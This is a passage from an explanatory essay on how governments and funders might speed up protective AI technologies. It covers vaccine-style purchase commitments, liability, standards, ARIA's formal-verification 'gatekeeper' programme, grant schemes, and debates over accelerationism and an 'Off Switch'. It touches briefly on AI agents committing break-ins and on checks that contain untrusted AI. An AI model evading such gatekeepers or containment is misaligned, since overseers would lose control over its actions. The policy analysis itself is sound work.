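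Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies then competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The projected need was 200 million doses a year, and each company got a share of the fund equal to the share of that need it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010, so each was entitled to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, as a top-up on early sales. Donors tied the money to capacity because, with a flat subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have collected the whole fund slowly from a small factory.

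By 2020 the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which the same international body bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison is useful but weak. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the programme, admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Rethink Priorities also cites an estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is expensive for a vaccine programme.

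For AI, the main limitation is that the pneumococcal vaccines were already in late trials. The commitment paid for factories, and nobody has yet shown that a commitment can bring about the research itself. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, found that the best design depends heavily on how close a product is to market. Tamper-resistant housings for AI chips are probably close enough. If they added $500 to the cost of each chip, a $500 million fund would cover the housings for a million chips. Encrypted chatbots are much further away, and distant targets get less political support, because companies with nearly finished products lobby harder and politicians want results before they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick results and some for distant goals.

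### Making customers buy protection

A government can also be the first customer. In 1962 the American military and space programmes bought practically every integrated circuit that American companies made, at about $50 each. By 1968 the average price was $2.33 and other buyers took most of the output, according to figures in John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). Rivalry with the Soviet Union created the early demand, so this case supports the view that a race can pay for useful technology. The Pentagon's contracts account for nearly all of the potential value of federal AI contracts, and it could create similar demand for attestation by refusing to buy AI services without it, though the resulting tools would suit military needs first.

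Liability can encourage invention without any public spending, but it can also drive companies out of a field. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied both effects in medicine. Patents on medical devices fell in American states that limited what doctors and hospitals could owe in malpractice cases, which suggests that the threat of paying damages had encouraged invention. But when suppliers of the plastics used in implants faced a sudden rise in lawsuits, invention of new implants fell sharply. An AI developer that had to pay for break-ins by its agents would have a strong reason to contain them. It would have a much weaker reason to prevent a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, because it couldn't pay more than it had.

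Safety standards deal with rivalry most directly, because all the competitors bear the cost. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90 per cent within a few years, though they had no proven way to do it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, although the government postponed the strictest limits. The carmakers went on competing, and foreign companies had to meet the same rules to sell in the United States. An AI rule could cover Chinese models sold to Americans in the same way, but not models that China uses at home.

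Standards have also produced a rare example of protection arriving before the hazard. Large quantum computers would break most of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers have been preparing replacements. The American standards agency NIST opened a public competition in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Sandberg treats this as a clear case of differential technology development. Everyone with secrets to keep could see the danger, an advantage that many AI tools lack.

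A standard also creates demand for as long as it is in force, so it suits tools, such as audits, that a temporary subsidy can't establish permanently.

### What funders are paying for now

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. It uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system does what its designers specified. People write a model of the system and a list of things it must never do. AI agents then write the software along with a proof that it never does them, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be extremely hard, so developers can use untrusted AI to search for it. The remaining danger is that people write the wrong specification.

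The programme has already changed course because of the race. It originally planned to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to release powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that check its actions. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that frontier models improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building the verification tools. ARIA also now thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. The race gave ARIA better models that it did not have to fund, which supports the crowding-in argument, but it also undermined the plan ARIA had wanted them for.

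A second ARIA programme funds ways for AI agents to deal securely with strangers' agents, and has a budget of £49.8 million according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026). ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes open-source tools, basic research and an "Arena" where teams will compete for several million pounds in prizes. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) puts the contract to build the Arena at up to £10 million. A public contest could produce rankings for security like those that already exist for capability.

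The UK AI Security Institute gives smaller grants to more people. According to its *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with a limit of £1 million each. OpenAI, a leading competitor, contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists another 20 projects, each receiving up to £200,000, to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI-related failures.

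Together these four British programmes come to just under £140 million over several years. Donors pledged several times as much for one vaccine.

Private funders are paying for some of what governments leave out. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help, including as neutral parties who verify agreements. This work is close to mutual verification, which has almost no customers. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, offices and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin to counter the concentration of AI in a few companies. Buterin's essay on d/acc also inspired a programme at the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First. In 2024, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported that founders receive living expenses for 12 weeks and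 the incubator gets an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

So far, these programmes have mostly published budgets, plans and lists of projects, which can't show whether researchers would have done the same work anyway. The institute could find out as Myers did, by following applicants who narrowly won a grant and others who narrowly missed one. At these grant sizes, his results suggest that most winners were already working on something similar. If so, the money would help them do more but wouldn't bring in many new people.

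### Describing the contest differently

Some critics would rather change the view of AI development as a single race, which makes protective work look like a distraction. One option is to describe many races, in chips, factories, medicine and exports, with no single finish line. Anyone who accepted this would put a lower value on reaching AGI first. In the worked example of two laboratories, halving the prize they believed was at stake moved a third of their staff to protective work. But a laboratory may value being first because it expects automated research to give it a permanent lead, and describing the competition differently doesn't show that this expectation is wrong.

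Companies could also race to build the safest or most reliable system. This would give them another reason to work on protection, but only if buyers, insurers or recruits reward it. As a small example, Amodei describes rivals copying the practices that attracted recruits to Anthropic. The risk is that companies will compete on whichever safety score is easiest to raise.

The most ambitious proposal is to end the race. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. Holding back makes sense for a government only if its rival probably will too, so the proposal depends on changing what each government expects of the other. Describing AI as a shared danger might start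 to change those expectations, but sustaining the change would require verification.

Buterin's alternative keeps the urgency. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes a person with a bear behind them and a fork in the road ahead, where one branch leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one. The person is in danger if they stand still, but also if they run without looking.

Sandberg's discussion of green technology suggests that words alone may not do much. He writes that competition, shared visions and a sense of importance can all motivate people, but in green technology they were rarely strong enough by themselves. Solar power became cheap through decades of funded research and growing sales, with the price of a panel falling about 20 per cent each time total shipments doubled.

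### Should anyone steer at all?

Guillaume Verdon, founder of the chip company Extropic, is the best-known opponent of steering. Under the name Beff Jezos, he promotes effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, he and Buterin debated whether anyone can or should steer AI. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from a16z crypto, describes e/acc as pushing progress as fast as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

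In the 2022 founding essay of e/acc, Verdon argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that markets and technology find these forms better than any planner could. Even if this is true over billions of years, it doesn't help anyone decide which technologies to fund in 2027. Markets also respond to patents, courts and government contracts, so they have never been free of steering. Nielsen points out that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, including asbestos and CFCs, even when large industries profited from them.

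The worry about power is harder to answer, because an authority strong enough to direct all of AI would itself be dangerous. But funding protective tools doesn't require such an authority. Sandberg notes that a useful tool needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of recognising its value, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. Having many funders also makes it more likely that one will make a mistake. If each has a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful tool because they believe it is defensive, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will.

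### Can anyone tell protection from capability?

It is easy to misjudge how research will be used. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that reflect little radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any attempt to sort a field into useful and harmful subjects would probably break down within ten years.

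Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. It also looks possible to separate defensive skills from offensive ones to some extent. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines acknowledges that the skills a model uses to patch a flaw can also help it attack one. But the company suspects that sorting bug reports, detecting intrusions and hardening systems help defenders more, while writing exploits and evading detection help attackers more. It is offering researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work of this kind, including attempts to train models that improve mainly at defence.

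People also disagree about what is harmful. Buterin saw this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which uses quadratic funding to give more matching money to projects with many small donors. After a dispute over payments to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond together to bad things than to good ones. This favours subsidising protection over penalising everything else, but it doesn't settle contested cases such as surveillance, which Bostrom once counted as protective and Buterin fears.

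Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration, even where everyone agrees on what counts as defence, because some technologies, biological weapons in particular, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A society with excellent software security could still suffer a catastrophic pandemic. If five kinds of defence each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, and failures were independent, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone but a poor one against funding it, since raising one of the five from 50 to 90 per cent would nearly double the overall chance. Their Off Switch also depends on monitoring computing power, so they want more of this kind of protective tool than almost anyone else does.

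### Would faster progress protect people better?

Clancy mainly asks whether speeding up science in general does more good than harm, given that it may also help people engineer deadly viruses. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Faster science would still be worth it if new biological dangers killed less than about 0.15 per cent of the population a year and could not end civilisation.

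Speed might even reduce danger. In economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so getting rich sooner can shorten the dangerous period. For example, if the chance of catastrophe were 1 per cent a year for 30 years, the total risk would be about 26 per cent. If faster growth raised the chance to 1.5 per cent a year but ended the danger after 15 years, the total would be about 20 per cent.

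This argument depends on the safety spending happening, and funding protective tools now can bring it forward. The conclusion also depends on whose forecasts are right. Clancy estimates that in a large forecasting tournament, the yearly risk of extinction implied by experts' forecasts was about 140 times that implied by the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions. One version of his model implies that science should not be sped up if the experts are right and the distant future is given a high value. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' view. He also left out AI, partly because large companies drive its development outside the academic system he models, so his results are at most suggestive about an AI race.

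### Where steering is most likely to work

Sandberg's chapter, which draws on his work with Sandbrink and colleagues, lists conditions that favour steering effort towards a protective tool. People should be able to judge the tool's effects, which is easier when it acts directly on a danger than when it is a general-purpose technology. Several independent funders should be able to back it. Extra money should speed it up, as it often does when few people work on something or a working core already exists. Sandberg also counts being unglamorous as a good sign. The tool has to reduce the risk, spread easily and be safe itself.

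Screening DNA orders meets most of these conditions. It blocks a specific danger, the software works, and improving it costs little. But it isn't used universally, so a standard would do more than another research grant. Patches for open-source software also have direct effects and spread freely, but there are too few people to check and install them. A grant to pay maintainers would address that.

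Targeted grants are a good way to fund work on records of what AI chips have computed, because few people do this work, it has little prestige, and cryptographers and hardware engineers already have much of the necessary knowledge. But these records reduce risk only if governments agree to use them. Encrypted computation for large models has a clear goal but no practical solution yet, so it suits a prize better than a promise to buy.

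Alignment research fits the list least well because its effects are hard to judge in advance, as the commercial success of training on human feedback showed. Funders of this research can limit the damage from bad guesses by paying for many different approaches, as the Alignment Project does.

In an earlier version of their paper, Sandbrink and colleagues argued that steering may also be useful late in a harmful technology's spread. Once attackers everywhere have AI that can find software flaws, nobody can take it back, but a hospital that installs its patches a week sooner is still safer.
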